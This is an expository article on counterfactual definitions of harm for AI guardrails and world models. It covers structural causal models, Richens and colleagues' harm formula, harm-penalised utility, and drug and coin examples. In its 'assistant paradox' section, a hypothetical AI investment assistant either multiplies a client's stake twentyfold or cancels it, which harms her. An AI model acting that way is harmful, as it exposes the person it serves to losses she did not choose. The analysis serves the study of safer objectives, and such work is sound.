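# Counterfactual and causal definitions of harm for probabilistic world models

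## World models, interventions and counterfactuals

A counterfactual definition of harm counts an action as harmful if the person affected would have fared better under some other action. The idea comes from moral philosophy and law. More recently, machine learning researchers have expressed it mathematically so that software can estimate how much harm an action is likely to do before anyone takes it. This requires more than a forecast, because the estimate compares the action's outcome with one that never happens. Whether a world model can supply that second outcome depends on what the model contains.

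### World models and guardrails

A world model, as used here, assigns probabilities to the outcomes of each available action. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make it one of three parts of a design for safe AI systems. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks, by a proof or a bound on probability, that the system meets the specification if the model is right. The researchers argue that without a world model, engineers can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, whereas most of what people want to prevent is an outcome in the world. In narrow fields, engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers, and scientists do so for epidemics. For open-ended settings, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety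 Research Priorities* (2025) lists candidates ranging from probabilistic causal models to abstractions of physical law, and describes them as still challenging to construct.

A guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) represents harm as a yes-or-no variable. In the paper's simplest case, the guardrail multiplies the probability of each state that might follow the action, according to the model, by the probability that the state counts as harmful, then adds the products. Suppose an action has a 2% chance of leading to an injury, which certainly counts as harm, and an 8% chance of leading to minor damage, which counts as harm one time in ten. The total is 2.8%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the action.

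Bengio and colleagues deliberately leave harm undefined, but in the sum above it depends only on the world's final state. A patient's death adds the same amount to the sum whether or not the patient would have lived without the treatment. Distinguishing these two cases requires a model that contains more than the probabilities of final states.

### A coin bet as a structural causal model

The usual candidate is a structural causal model (SCM), which consists of equations that determine each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, together with a probability distribution over the noise. The noise represents all factors outside the model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) write in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that in many applications the noise represents the individual, such as a particular patient or student. Once the noise values are fixed,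 the equations determine every other variable.

A bet makes a convenient small example. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, take it from a textbook by Peters and co-authors: a player wins $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, guesses heads, and loses. There are two observed variables, the guess A and the payment Y. The noise U is the side on which the coin lands, heads or tails with equal probability. The equation for the payment is

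Y = 10,000 if A = U, and Y = 0 otherwise.

The guess also needs an equation. To show some differences that don't appear in the bet alone, suppose many people have played. Half of them glimpsed the coin and named the side they saw, and the rest guessed at random.

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions about such a system into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Association concerns which things occur together in the records, as when patients with a symptom are more likely to have a disease. In the coin game, one question of this kind is what share of the players who guessed heads won. The answer is 75%, because half of them had glimpsed the coin and always won, while the others won half the time. A list of past rounds is enough to find this share.

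Intervention concerns what happens if someone imposes an action. Pearl's example is roughly "If I take aspirin, will my headache go?" In the model, imposing heads means replacing the equation for the guess with A = heads, an operation Pearl writes as do(A = heads). The player must then say heads even after glimpsing the coin, so heads wins 50% of the time. Imposing tails also wins 50% of the time, so guessing one side rather than the other has no effect on the chance of winning. In the records, people who said heads won three times in four, which is misleading because the coin influenced their guesses. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning actions at random. It reveals the interventional distribution, which gives the probabilities of outcomes when an action is imposed. A world model that gives these probabilities for each available action operates at the level of intervention.

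A counterfactual question is about a particular case that has already happened, such as whether aspirin stopped this headache, or whether a player who guessed heads and lost a coin toss would have won by guessing tails. The player would certainly have won, because the coin must have landed tails. Wang and colleagues measure the effects in money. The choice of guess has an interventional effect of zero but, for this player, a counterfactual effect of $10,000.

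If the house instead ignores the guess and pays whenever the coin shows heads, each imposed guess still wins half the time. A trial that recorded only guesses and payments could not distinguish this game from the original, however many rounds it ran. Yet a player who loses under the new rules would also have lost with the other guess. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that data from one level almost always leave questions at higher levels unanswered. Pearl notes, however, that a model that can be used to answer counterfactual questions can also be used to answer questions about interventions and associations.

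### The counterfactual calculation

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) summarises Pearl's three steps for computing a counterfactual, which are usually called abduction, action and prediction. For the losing player, the steps are as follows.

1. Abduction: infer the noise from what happened. The player said heads and received nothing, so by the payment equation the coin showed tails.
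2. Action: replace the equation for the guess with A = tails. The payment equation stays as it was, and so does the coin.
3. Prediction: recompute the outcome. With U = tails and A = tails, the payment is $10,000.

Under the rules that ignore the guess, the same steps give a payment of zero. Cases like this are why *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, warns that counterfactual answers depend strongly on how the noise enters the equations. The textbook also treats the procedure as the definition of a counterfactual within an SCM, so there is no separate quantity to check the result against.

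*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that the procedure answers an interventional question if the abduction step is left out, and an associational question if the action step is left out. In the coin bet, dropping abduction returns the coin to even odds, so a guess of tails is worth $5,000 on average, the same as a guess of heads.

The calculation also assumes that the actual and imagined worlds share the same noise. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) illustrates this with a model in which Z is the sum of X, Y and a noise term. If we observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, the noise term must be −1. If Y had been 3, Z would have been 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. X stays at 1 because X influences Y in this model, not the reverse, and changing an action alters only its downstream effects.

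In both examples the evidence determines the noise completely. More often it only narrows the possibilities, and the answer is then a probability. Wu and Wang describe a group of patients of whom 50% survive only if treated, 30% survive only if untreated, 10% survive either way and 10% die either way. The noise here is the patient's type. If a treated patient dies, they must be one of those who survive only if untreated (30% of the group) or those who die either way (10%). Provided that doctors did not choose whom to treat by type, the probability that this patient would have lived without treatment is 30/40, or 75%, even though treatment raises the group's survival rate from 40% to 60%.

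But this calculation requires knowing the four percentages. Wu and Wang caution that two prerequisites may limit the procedure's use: an SCM that describes how the data arise, and noise that one can recover from it.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians often write the same ideas in a different notation. A potential outcome is the outcome an individual would have under a given action. Y0 is the outcome under the default action, which is used for comparison, and Y1 is the outcome under the alternative. If the default is no treatment, then for the patient who died, Y1 is death, and Y0 is survival with a probability of 75%. Wang and colleagues trace the framework to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomised experiments and Donald Rubin's 1974 extension of it to observational studies.

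Under the consistency assumption, which links the notation to data, an individual's actual outcome equals the potential outcome for the action actually taken. A patient either received the treatment or did not, so nobody ever observes both potential outcomes. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Repetition does not solve it, because researchers cannot go back and withhold a drug from people who have already taken it, as Pearl observes, and another round of the coin bet would use a new toss.

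For many purposes the gap does not matter, because the average of Y1 − Y0 over a population is the average of Y1 minus the average of Y0, and a randomised trial can estimate these from two separate groups. Wu and Wang use this fact to classify quantities. A quantity is interventional if it depends only on the distribution of each potential outcome taken separately, and counterfactual if it depends on the joint counterfactual distribution, meaning the probabilities of pairs of potential outcomes for the same individual. In their group of patients, the gain of 20 percentage points in survival is interventional. It equals the 50% whom treatment saves minus the 30% whom it kills. Those two shares are counterfactual, and a trial that finds survival rates of 60% with treatment and 40% without is not enough to determine them.

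Some statisticians doubt that one should reason about such pairs. Saying that this patient would have lived without treatment assumes that the untreated outcome was a settled fact about the patient, not a matter of chance. Wu and Wang adopt this assumption for questions about individuals, mainly as a working device, and acknowledge that it departs from the usual statistical view of outcomes as random. Philip Dawid's alternative framework, as Wang and colleagues describe it, stays entirely within the observable world and expresses causation through independence relations among decisions, observations and consequences. It still allows questions about how a treatment affects survival rates, but a definition of harm that relies on what would have happened to a particular person has no obvious place in it.

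### The counterfactual comparative account of harm

The leading philosophical definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, says that an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Carlson (2018) gives this as the standard formulation. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the account as the most widely accepted definition and turns it into a formula. Its defenders include Joel Feinberg, whose version dates from 1984, and Klocksiem, who holds in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) that the comparison is sensitive to context. An event can harm someone in one respect without harming her overall. In an example from Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, a footballer twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. The injury harms her in one respect, but with the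 bonus she earns for the goal she may be better off overall.

Hanna (2016), in *Harm*, takes "without it" to refer to the closest possible world in which the event does not occur. With an SCM, one can compute a version of this by changing the action while keeping the noise and the remaining equations fixed. Suppose that an adviser plays the coin bet for a client and says heads, but the coin shows tails. If the adviser had said tails, the client would be $10,000 richer, so by that comparison the guess harmed her. If the adviser had stayed out of the game, she would have been no better off, so the verdict also depends on the choice of default action. Statistics about the two guesses could not determine the verdict, since both win equally often.

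Courts face the same kind of question in civil cases. As Pearl describes the standard, a defendant is responsible for an injury if, more likely than not, it would not have occurred without the defendant's action. In Wu and Wang's group of patients, there is a 75% probability that a treated patient who died would have survived without the treatment. That meets the standard, even though the treatment raises survival by 20 percentage points.

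A guardrail has to assess a treatment before it is given, when nobody yet knows who will die. If harm means death, the probability of harm for a patient from this group is 40% with treatment and 60% without it, so treatment looks safer. If harm means that the patient dies and would otherwise have lived, the probability is 30% with treatment and zero without it, because withholding treatment is the default. The designs described earlier allow the counterfactual definition, since Dalrymple and colleagues let safety specifications contain counterfactual queries, and Bengio and colleagues let the probability of harm be any function of the world model. But a world model that contains only the two survival rates does not determine the 30%.

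## Two treatments with the same survival rate

A disease kills half of the patients who receive no treatment, and doctors can choose between two drugs. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover on their own, so 80% survive in total. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%, so 80% survive here too. Richens and colleagues open their paper with this example because the two survival rates are the same.

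Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. They cite no survey, but they give a plausible reason. Anyone who dies after treatment 1 dies of the disease and would have died without the treatment, whereas the deaths after treatment 2 are caused by the drug and include some people who would have recovered if left alone. A guardrail that defines harm as death would compute a 20% probability of harm for each drug, so it could not reproduce the doctors' preference.

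### An SCM for the two treatments

The description so far leaves open which patients each drug cures or kills. In an appendix, Richens and colleagues settle this with an SCM in which three hidden factors, perhaps genetic ones, determine how a patient responds:

- Half of all patients are robust, meaning that they recover without treatment.
- 40% are resistant to treatment 1, so that drug does nothing for them.
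- 20% are allergic to treatment 2, and that drug kills them.

The factors are independent. Learning that a patient is robust, for example, does not change the probability that the patient is allergic. Together the factors make up the noise term of the model. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies, and its equation depends on the action:

- No treatment: Y = 1 if the patient is robust.
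- Treatment 1: Y = 1 if the patient is robust or not resistant.
- Treatment 2: Y = 1 if the patient is not allergic.

In all other cases Y = 0. Every patient therefore has three potential outcomes: Y0 without treatment, Y1 with treatment 1 and Y2 with treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails only in patients who are resistant and not robust, who make up 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of patients. Treatment 2 fails in the 20% who are allergic, so both treatments have an 80% survival rate.

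Because a patient's factors stay the same whichever action the doctor takes, the model also gives the joint counterfactual distribution. The last two columns show what share of patients falls into each group under each drug.

| Without treatment | With the drug | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | Survives | 50% | 40% |
| Dies | Survives | 30% | 40% |
| Survives | Dies | 0% | 10% |
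| Dies | Dies | 20% | 10% |

For both drugs, the first two rows add up to the 80% survival rate with treatment, and the first and third rows add up to the 50% survival rate without it. The second row is half the cure rate, because half of the patients whom each drug cures are robust and would have recovered anyway. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients but saves 30%, and treatment 2 cures 80% but saves 40%.

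### The formula for harm and benefit

To turn the counterfactual comparative account into a formula, Richens and colleagues compare utilities. U(a, x, y) is the utility of the person affected when an agent takes action a in context x and outcome y follows. (In the coin bet U was the noise; from here on it is utility.) The context covers relevant facts that the action cannot influence, such as a patient's medical history. With 0 as the default action, the harm caused by action a, given that outcome y occurred, is

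h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y0 = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(0, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default might have produced.

The first factor is the probability that the default would have led to y′, given the action, the context and the actual outcome. It comes from the SCM by abduction, action and prediction. The difference inside the braces is the utility that the person would have had under the default minus the utility that she actually has. If it is negative, she is better off as things are, and taking the maximum with zero removes that case from the sum. The benefit has the same form with the subtraction reversed:

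b(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y0 = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(a, x, y) − U(0, x, y′)}.

Without the maximum, patients whom a drug saves would offset patients whom it kills. Both treatments would then score −0.3, since treatment 1 gives 0 − 0.3 and treatment 2 gives 0.1 − 0.4. The maximum prevents this because it applies to each pair of outcomes before averaging, so the formula needs the joint distribution and not just the two survival rates.

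In the example, patients care only about survival, so utility equals Y. The utility difference in the harm formula is then positive only for a patient who dies after treatment and would have lived without it. A treatment's expected harm is the probability of this combination, shown in the third row of the table, and its expected benefit is the probability in the second row. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4.

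Treatment 1 has zero expected harm because this utility function counts only survival, and the treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Suppose that the drug also has side effects that lower every patient's utility by 0.05. The 50% who survive either way and the 20% who die either way now lose 0.05 each, so the expected harm is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The 30% whom the drug saves gain 0.95 instead of 1, so the expected benefit falls to 0.285.

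### Harm after a death and harm before a decision

The formula includes the actual outcome, so it can be applied after the outcome is known. If a patient has died after treatment 2, the third equation implies that the patient was allergic. The death is not evidence of whether the patient was robust, so there is still a 50% chance that the patient would have recovered untreated, and the harm is 0.5. For a patient who died after treatment 1, the harm is zero, because only patients who are not robust die after that treatment.

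A harm of 0.5 is an expected value. The patient either would have lived, in which case the harm was 1, or would have died anyway, in which case it was 0, and the evidence does not show which. If a test before treatment had shown that the patient was robust, the result would be part of the context x and the harm would be 1.

A doctor who has yet to choose a drug does not know the outcome. The expected harm is the average of the harm over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

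E[h | a, x] = Σ P(y | a, x) × h(a, x, y).

Under treatment 2, a patient dies with probability 0.2. Each death involves a harm of 0.5 and survival involves none, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Expected benefit is calculated the same way. A survivor of treatment 1 would have died untreated with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so the expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. For a survivor of treatment 2, that probability is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

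A court judges a death that has already occurred, and the probability that treatment 2 caused it is exactly 50%, just short of the more-likely-than-not standard. A guardrail evaluates the treatment in advance, so it needs the 10%. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes retrospective measures, which concern whether a treatment caused a bad outcome, from the prospective "fraction negatively affected", the probability that a treatment makes an individual's outcome worse. It classes the measure of Richens and colleagues as retrospective, but that measure's expected value equals the fraction negatively affected when utility is survival.

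Treatment 2 kills the 10% of patients who are allergic and not robust, yet the formula assigns no harm to their deaths, because the disease would have killed them anyway. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, agree that treatment 1 causes less harm, but on their definition it harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, all those it kills. They object to the but-for test, under which an action causes an outcome only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. They also compare each drug with every alternative, not only with no treatment, so treatment 1 harms the patients who die after it but would have survived treatment 2. In the SCM above, these are 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 16% of patients.

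Richens and colleagues reply that people would usually call treatment 1 less effective for those patients, not harmful. Both definitions rank the drugs in the same order, but they can lead to different decisions when a guardrail has a fixed limit. If the limit is a 5% probability of harm, the guardrail permits treatment 1 under the first definition and blocks both drugs under the second.

### Expected benefit minus expected harm

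For both drugs, expected benefit minus expected harm is 0.3, which is also the gain in survival over no treatment. The first theorem in Richens and colleagues establishes that this is no coincidence. For any action a and default 0,

E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x] = E[U | a, x] − E[U | 0, x].

The proof is short. Let u be a person's utility under the action and v the same person's utility under the default. If u is larger, max{0, u − v} is u − v and max{0, v − u} is zero. If v is larger, the first is zero and the second is v − u. In both cases, and also when the two are equal,

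max{0, u − v} − max{0, v − u} = u − v.

Averaging both sides over the joint distribution of u and v turns the left side into expected benefit minus expected harm. The right side becomes the expected utility of the action minus that of the default, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. This last step assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

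The right side of the theorem requires only the outcome probabilities for each action separately. Those probabilities therefore determine the difference between benefit and harm, but not the size of either. Treatment 2 has 0.1 more benefit and 0.1 more harm than treatment 1, so the difference is the same for both. An agent that maximises expected utility will accept any increase in harm that comes with an equal increase in benefit. As a remedy, Richens and colleagues propose harm-penalised utility, which gives extra weight to harm.

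Both drugs have an 80% survival rate and a 20% death rate, so any calculation that starts from these probabilities must give both drugs the same result, whether it uses the average, the variance, the worst case or the reduction in mortality compared with no treatment. A rule that prefers treatment 1 because it is less harmful would need a separate value for the harm, but by the theorem the survival rates determine only the 0.3.

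In a lung cancer trial that Yan and colleagues cite, 67.2% of patients who received pembrolizumab with chemotherapy had severe adverse events, compared with 65.8% in the placebo group. If we take these percentages at face value and assume that utility depends only on avoiding such an event, then by the theorem the expected harm of adding pembrolizumab exceeds its expected benefit by 1.4 percentage points. The drug may have caused events in 1.4% of patients and prevented none, or it may have caused them in 11.4% and prevented them in 10%.

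More detailed records can help reveal the harm. If doctors could test for robustness, they would find that treatment 2 lowers survival among robust patients from 100% to 80%. But most traits doctors can observe would only correlate with robustness, so each subgroup would still contain both kinds of patient. As Yan and colleagues point out, a comparison within a subgroup still compares two averages and does not show how many individuals the treatment made worse off.

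Richens and colleagues also consider a reward that penalises a death after treatment 2 more than a death after treatment 1. This produces the right choice here, but only because the designer already knows how the drugs work. In a different population, treatment 2 could kill only patients who would have died anyway, while treatment 1 kills some robust ones, with both survival rates still at 80%. The reward would still favour treatment 1, even though it is now the more harmful drug. Richens and colleagues prove, under a mild condition on the person's utility, that every objective based only on the context, the action and the actual outcome fails after some such change.

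### The assumption behind the 10%

The expected harm of treatment 2 is the share of patients who are both robust and allergic. Richens and colleagues calculate it by multiplying 0.5 by 0.2. This is valid only because they assume that the two factors are independent, meaning that a lethal reaction is equally likely in patients who would have recovered untreated and in those who would not.

The survival rates give no evidence for that assumption. If only patients who are not robust could be allergic, treatment 2 would save 30% of patients and kill 20% who would have died anyway, and the other 50% would live either way. These percentages are the same as for treatment 1, so the harm would be zero. If only robust patients could be allergic, the harm would be 0.2 and the benefit 0.5. Whichever patients could be allergic, 80% survive with treatment 2 and benefit minus harm is 0.3.

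The zero for treatment 1 follows from the equation for that drug, under which robust patients always survive, whether or not resistance and robustness are independent. The survival rate does depend on independence, since only 60% of patients would survive treatment 1 if every resistant patient lacked robustness.

Richens and colleagues can state these harms exactly because they stipulate the mechanisms. Their theoretical results also assume a known SCM, which they concede is unlikely in complex domains. For a real drug, someone would have to find out whether the patients who react badly are the ones who would have recovered, and a randomised trial that recorded only survival could not show this.

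## An investment assistant and a drug dose: choosing actions under harm aversion

Suppose that researchers have worked out how both drugs act, so that doctors know that 10% of all patients would live without treatment but die with treatment 2. They still have to decide how heavily that 10% should count, because expected utility gives harm no more weight than benefit. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a multiple of the harm from the utility:

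V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ h(a, x, y).

V is the harm-penalised utility, and λ is the harm aversion. When λ = 0, the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. A positive λ makes it averse to harm, and a negative λ makes it seek harm.

The theorem from the previous section shows what λ does. Expected utility equals the default's expected utility plus expected benefit minus expected harm, so

E[V | a, x] = E[U | 0, x] + E[b | a, x] − (1 + λ) E[h | a, x].

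Each unit of harm lowers utility by 1, and the penalty subtracts another λ from the agent's objective. The agent therefore accepts an extra unit of harm only if it brings at least 1 + λ extra units of benefit.

Treatment 1 scores 0.8 for any λ, and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ breaks the tie in favour of treatment 1. But suppose treatment 1 is unavailable. Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so it beats no treatment only if λ is below 3. An agent with λ = 4 would leave patients untreated, with a 50% chance of survival, even though treatment 2 would raise that chance to 80%.

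### Alice's investment

Richens and colleagues compare harm aversion with ordinary caution in an example they call the assistant paradox. Alice invests $80 in the stock market and expects a normally distributed return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. She asks an AI assistant to manage the investment, and it finds three options. It can multiply the investment by any factor K from 0 to 20, which multiplies the return by K. It can make a trade that is certain to add $10 to the return. Or it can cancel the investment and give Alice her $80 back. The default is to leave the investment alone, and utility is the money Alice receives.

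| Action | Mean return | Standard deviation | Expected harm | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Multiply by 20 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $158 | $2,058 |
| Make the trade | $110 | $100 | $0 | $10 |
| Cancel | $80 | $0 | $51 | $31 |

An agent that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

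The usual remedy in portfolio theory is to penalise variance, so that the agent maximises the mean return minus β times its variance. For the three actions this gives:

- Multiply by K: 100K − 10,000βK². The best factor is K = 1/(200β), up to the limit of 20, and below that limit the score is 1/(4β).
- Make the trade: 110 − 10,000β.
- Cancel: 80.

The trade beats cancelling only if β is below 0.003, and it beats the best multiple only if β is between about 0.0032 and 0.0078. No β satisfies both conditions, so the variance-averse agent never makes the trade, even though the trade would leave Alice $10 richer in every case. The agent cancels once β exceeds 0.003125. Richens and colleagues write that the agent will reduce or even cancel the investment, but with these numbers it never reduces the investment without cancelling it. Just below the threshold, it still multiplies the investment by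 1.6.

The penalty applies to all the variance in Alice's return, including the variance she accepted when she invested. The trade leaves that variance in place, so it gets the full penalty. Cancelling removes the variance and scores well, but it harms Alice by $51 on average because she misses out on every return above $80.

If the trade added more than $11.25, it would be the best choice for some values of β. But however large the sure gain, an agent with a high enough β would still give it up and cancel.

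A harm-averse agent assigns no harm to the trade, because the same market movement determines Alice's return with and without it. Multiplying the investment does harm only when the market return is negative, which happens 16% of the time. Averaged over all cases, each unit added to K brings about $8.33 of harm and $108.33 of benefit, a ratio of 1 to 13. The agent therefore multiplies by 20 if λ is below about 11.9 and makes the trade if λ is above that. (The switch comes slightly before λ = 12 because the trade offers $10 for no harm at all.)

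So even an agent with λ = 10, which sounds very averse to harm, puts Alice at risk of losing thousands of dollars. Harm aversion changes how much benefit is needed to offset a given harm, and here the benefit is large because utility is linear in money. If Alice dreaded large losses, her utility function would have to reflect that.

The assistant can easily work out the counterfactual in this example. An $80 investment doesn't move the market, so anyone can later look up what it would have returned. A patient's response to a dose she did not take is much harder to establish.

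### The dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues next apply harm-penalised utility to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They take their model from Crippa and Orsini (2016), in *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*, who combined five randomised trials in schizoaffective patients. The trials measured improvement on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), which scores 30 symptoms from 1 to 7. With a dose of a milligrams per day, the model for a patient's improvement is

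y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε,

where f is a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, ε is noise, and the coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ average 0.937 and −1.156. The negative second coefficient bends the line downwards. The average effect rises quickly at low doses, flattens out, and peaks at 19.32 mg/day, where patients improve by 10.40 points more than on placebo (95% confidence interval 7.48 to 13.30).

When the utility is improvement and the default is a zero dose, the best dose is 19.3 mg/day for an agent that is indifferent to harm and 17.3 mg/day for one with harm aversion λ = 100. Richens and colleagues also report that a dose below the peak can reduce harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. They defend such a large λ by arguing that medical interventions need a high ratio of benefit to harm.

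The percentage reductions in harm are small when converted to PANSS points. With the published coefficients, Richens and colleagues' formula gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points at 19.3 mg/day, compared with an average effect of 10.4 points. The 90% reduction occurs at roughly 16.3 mg/day. It removes less than 0.005 points of harm and gives up about 0.2 points of effect, so only an agent with a λ above 40 would prefer it to the peak dose. They conclude that ignoring harm will often lead to extreme harm values, but the harm in this example is not extreme.

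Harm here also means only that a patient's symptoms improve less than they would have on placebo. The model omits side effects, a common reason for choosing a lower dose. Crippa and Orsini note that drug developers often want a dose almost as effective as the best one but with fewer side effects, and they estimate that 10.43 mg/day achieves 80% of the maximum effect.

### What ties a patient's two responses together

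The definition of harm compares one patient's improvement on the drug with the same patient's improvement on placebo. Crippa and Orsini had no data of this kind, because each trial assigned each patient to only one dose. They worked from the published mean, standard deviation and number of patients for each dose group.

The coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ are random effects, so they vary around their averages. In Crippa and Orsini's method, they vary between trials because trials differ in design and participants. Richens and colleagues treat the same variation as the noise in an SCM, so that each draw of the coefficients fixes an individual's response at every dose. Their harm of 0.005 points comes from the roughly 1 in 230 draws in which the drug does worse than placebo at 19.3 mg/day. If the coefficients vary between trials, such a draw represents a trial in which the drug made patients worse on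 average, and we can infer little from it about how many individuals the drug made worse.

They also assume, for simplicity, that the two coefficients vary independently. In the one trial that Crippa and Orsini work through in detail, the estimates of the two coefficients have a correlation of about −0.93. If the random effects had the same correlation, high values of θ₁ would usually come with low values of θ₂, the effect at 19.3 mg/day would vary much less, and the harm would be practically zero.

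A different assumption, about how patients vary, matters far more. Within each dose group, patients' improvements had a standard deviation of 18 to 29 points, much larger than the average effect. Richens and colleagues put this variation into the noise term ε and give ε the same value in the actual and counterfactual worlds, so it cancels when they subtract one outcome from the other. They therefore assume that a patient who does 20 points better than average on the drug would also have done 20 points better than average on placebo.

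Suppose instead that a patient's improvements on the drug and on placebo were independent, each with a standard deviation of 25 points. The average effect would still be 10.4 points, and the trials could have produced the same published figures. But the expected harm at 19.3 mg/day would be about 9.5 points rather than 0.005. The expected benefit would be about 19.9 points, only 2.1 times the harm, so any agent with a λ above 1.1 would choose to give no drug. Full independence is implausible because some patients are more severely ill than others whichever drug they take, but a perfect match is implausible too. The 17.3 mg/day figure depends on the model's assumption of a perfect match, which the trial data do not support over other assumptions.

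The same problem affects another result from the model. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that maximises average improvement minus β times its variance. In the original model, variance rises with the dose, so this agent picks a lower dose and does less harm. They then add a noise term η(10 − 0.5a), where η is standard normal, so that untreated patients vary widely and patients on higher doses vary less. In this environment, they say, the variance-averse agent does more harm than an agent that maximises only the average effect.

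With β at about 0.5, the variance-averse agent chooses roughly 17 mg/day. If η is separate from the random effects, as the equation suggests, the expected harm is about 0.59 points at 17 mg/day and 0.88 at 19.3 mg/day, so the variance-averse agent does less harm and the claim is false. If a single noise term produces both kinds of variation, much as an appendix merges the original model's two random effects, the expected harm is about 0.14 points at 17 mg/day and 0.10 at 19.3 mg/day, so the variance-averse agent does more harm and the claim is true. Both versions give the same distribution of outcomes at every dose.

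### Three theorems about objectives

This kind of ambiguity is central to a more general argument about what an agent can achieve without counterfactuals. A factual objective is the expected value of some function J(a, x, y), which depends only on the context, the action and the outcome that occurs. Expected utility and the usual reward functions of machine learning are factual objectives. So is a reward that a system learns from human feedback, even if the people who give the feedback are trying to discourage harm. (A variance penalty doesn't quite fit the definition, because variance is a property of the whole distribution, but the argument below covers it too.)

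Richens and colleagues' minimum standard for acceptable behaviour is to avoid strictly harmful actions. An action is strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Cancelling Alice's investment is strictly harmful, because the trade has a higher expected return and does no harm. Multiplying it by 20 is not, because no other action has as high an expected return. An objective is strictly harmful in an environment if an agent that maximises it could choose a strictly harmful action there.

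Their second theorem states that maximising expected harm-penalised utility is not strictly harmful in any environment, for any utility function and default, as long as λ is positive. The proof is that if another action had at least as much expected utility and less expected harm, it would have a higher expected V, so the agent would have chosen it.

The third and fourth theorems concern changes in the environment. An outcome distributional shift is a change in the equation that determines the outcome or in the noise that affects it. Both theorems also require the person's utility to be outcome dependent, which means that the best outcome of each action must be better than the worst outcome of every other. A patient who would rather die treated than live untreated would violate this condition. Few real preferences violate it, and when they do, the agent doesn't need to learn about outcomes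 because it can choose between the actions without knowing them.

Under the third theorem, if utility is outcome dependent for the default and one other action, some shift makes maximising expected utility strictly harmful. The proof constructs an environment in which the two actions have equal expected utility and uncertain outcomes. The default does no harm, because an action compared with itself makes nobody worse off. The other action does some harm, but an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer the default.

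This result is narrow. An agent that maximises expected utility never chooses an action with less expected utility than another, so it can be strictly harmful only when a less harmful action has exactly the same expected utility. If the harmful action were better by even one cent, it would no longer count as strictly harmful.

The fourth theorem is much broader. If utility is outcome dependent for the default and two other actions, then every factual objective is strictly harmful under some shift. A reward used as a proxy for harm, such as the extra penalty for deaths after treatment 2, can work in a particular environment, but by the theorem no such reward works in every environment.

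### Two environments with the same statistics

The proof depends on a pair of environments, and a small example is enough to show how it works. Suppose that half of all patients survive without treatment, half survive with drug A, and half survive with drug B. Utility is survival, and the default is no treatment. A patient's response to drug B is independent of what would happen without treatment, so 25% of all patients would live without treatment but die with drug B. The two environments differ only in how drug A's effects are distributed among patients:

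| Without treatment | With drug A | Milder environment | Harsher environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | Survives | 35% | 15% |
| Dies | Survives | 15% | 35% |
| Survives | Dies | 15% | 35% |
| Dies | Dies | 35% | 15% |

In both environments, 50% of patients survive with drug A and 50% survive without treatment. The expected harm of drug A (third row) is 15% in the milder environment, which is lower than drug B's, and 35% in the harsher one, which is higher.

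Suppose an agent chooses between the two drugs by maximising some factual objective J. In the milder environment drug B is strictly harmful, because drug A has the same survival rate and does less harm. To avoid drug B, the agent must give drug A the higher expected J. In the harsher environment drug A is strictly harmful, so drug B must have the higher expected J. But the expected J of each drug depends only on its outcome probabilities, which are the same in both environments, so the agent must rank the drugs the same way in both. It can therefore choose the more harmful drug in one of the environments, or in either of them if the drugs have equal expected J.

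The general proof extends the example to any utility function that meets the condition. Richens and colleagues concentrate each action's probability on its best and worst outcomes and set the probabilities so that all the actions have the same expected utility. They then shift probability between pairs of potential outcomes, as in the table. This changes the harm of one action without changing anything observable. If the two actions start with unequal harm, Richens and colleagues first mix the more harmful one at random with the default until the harms are equal.

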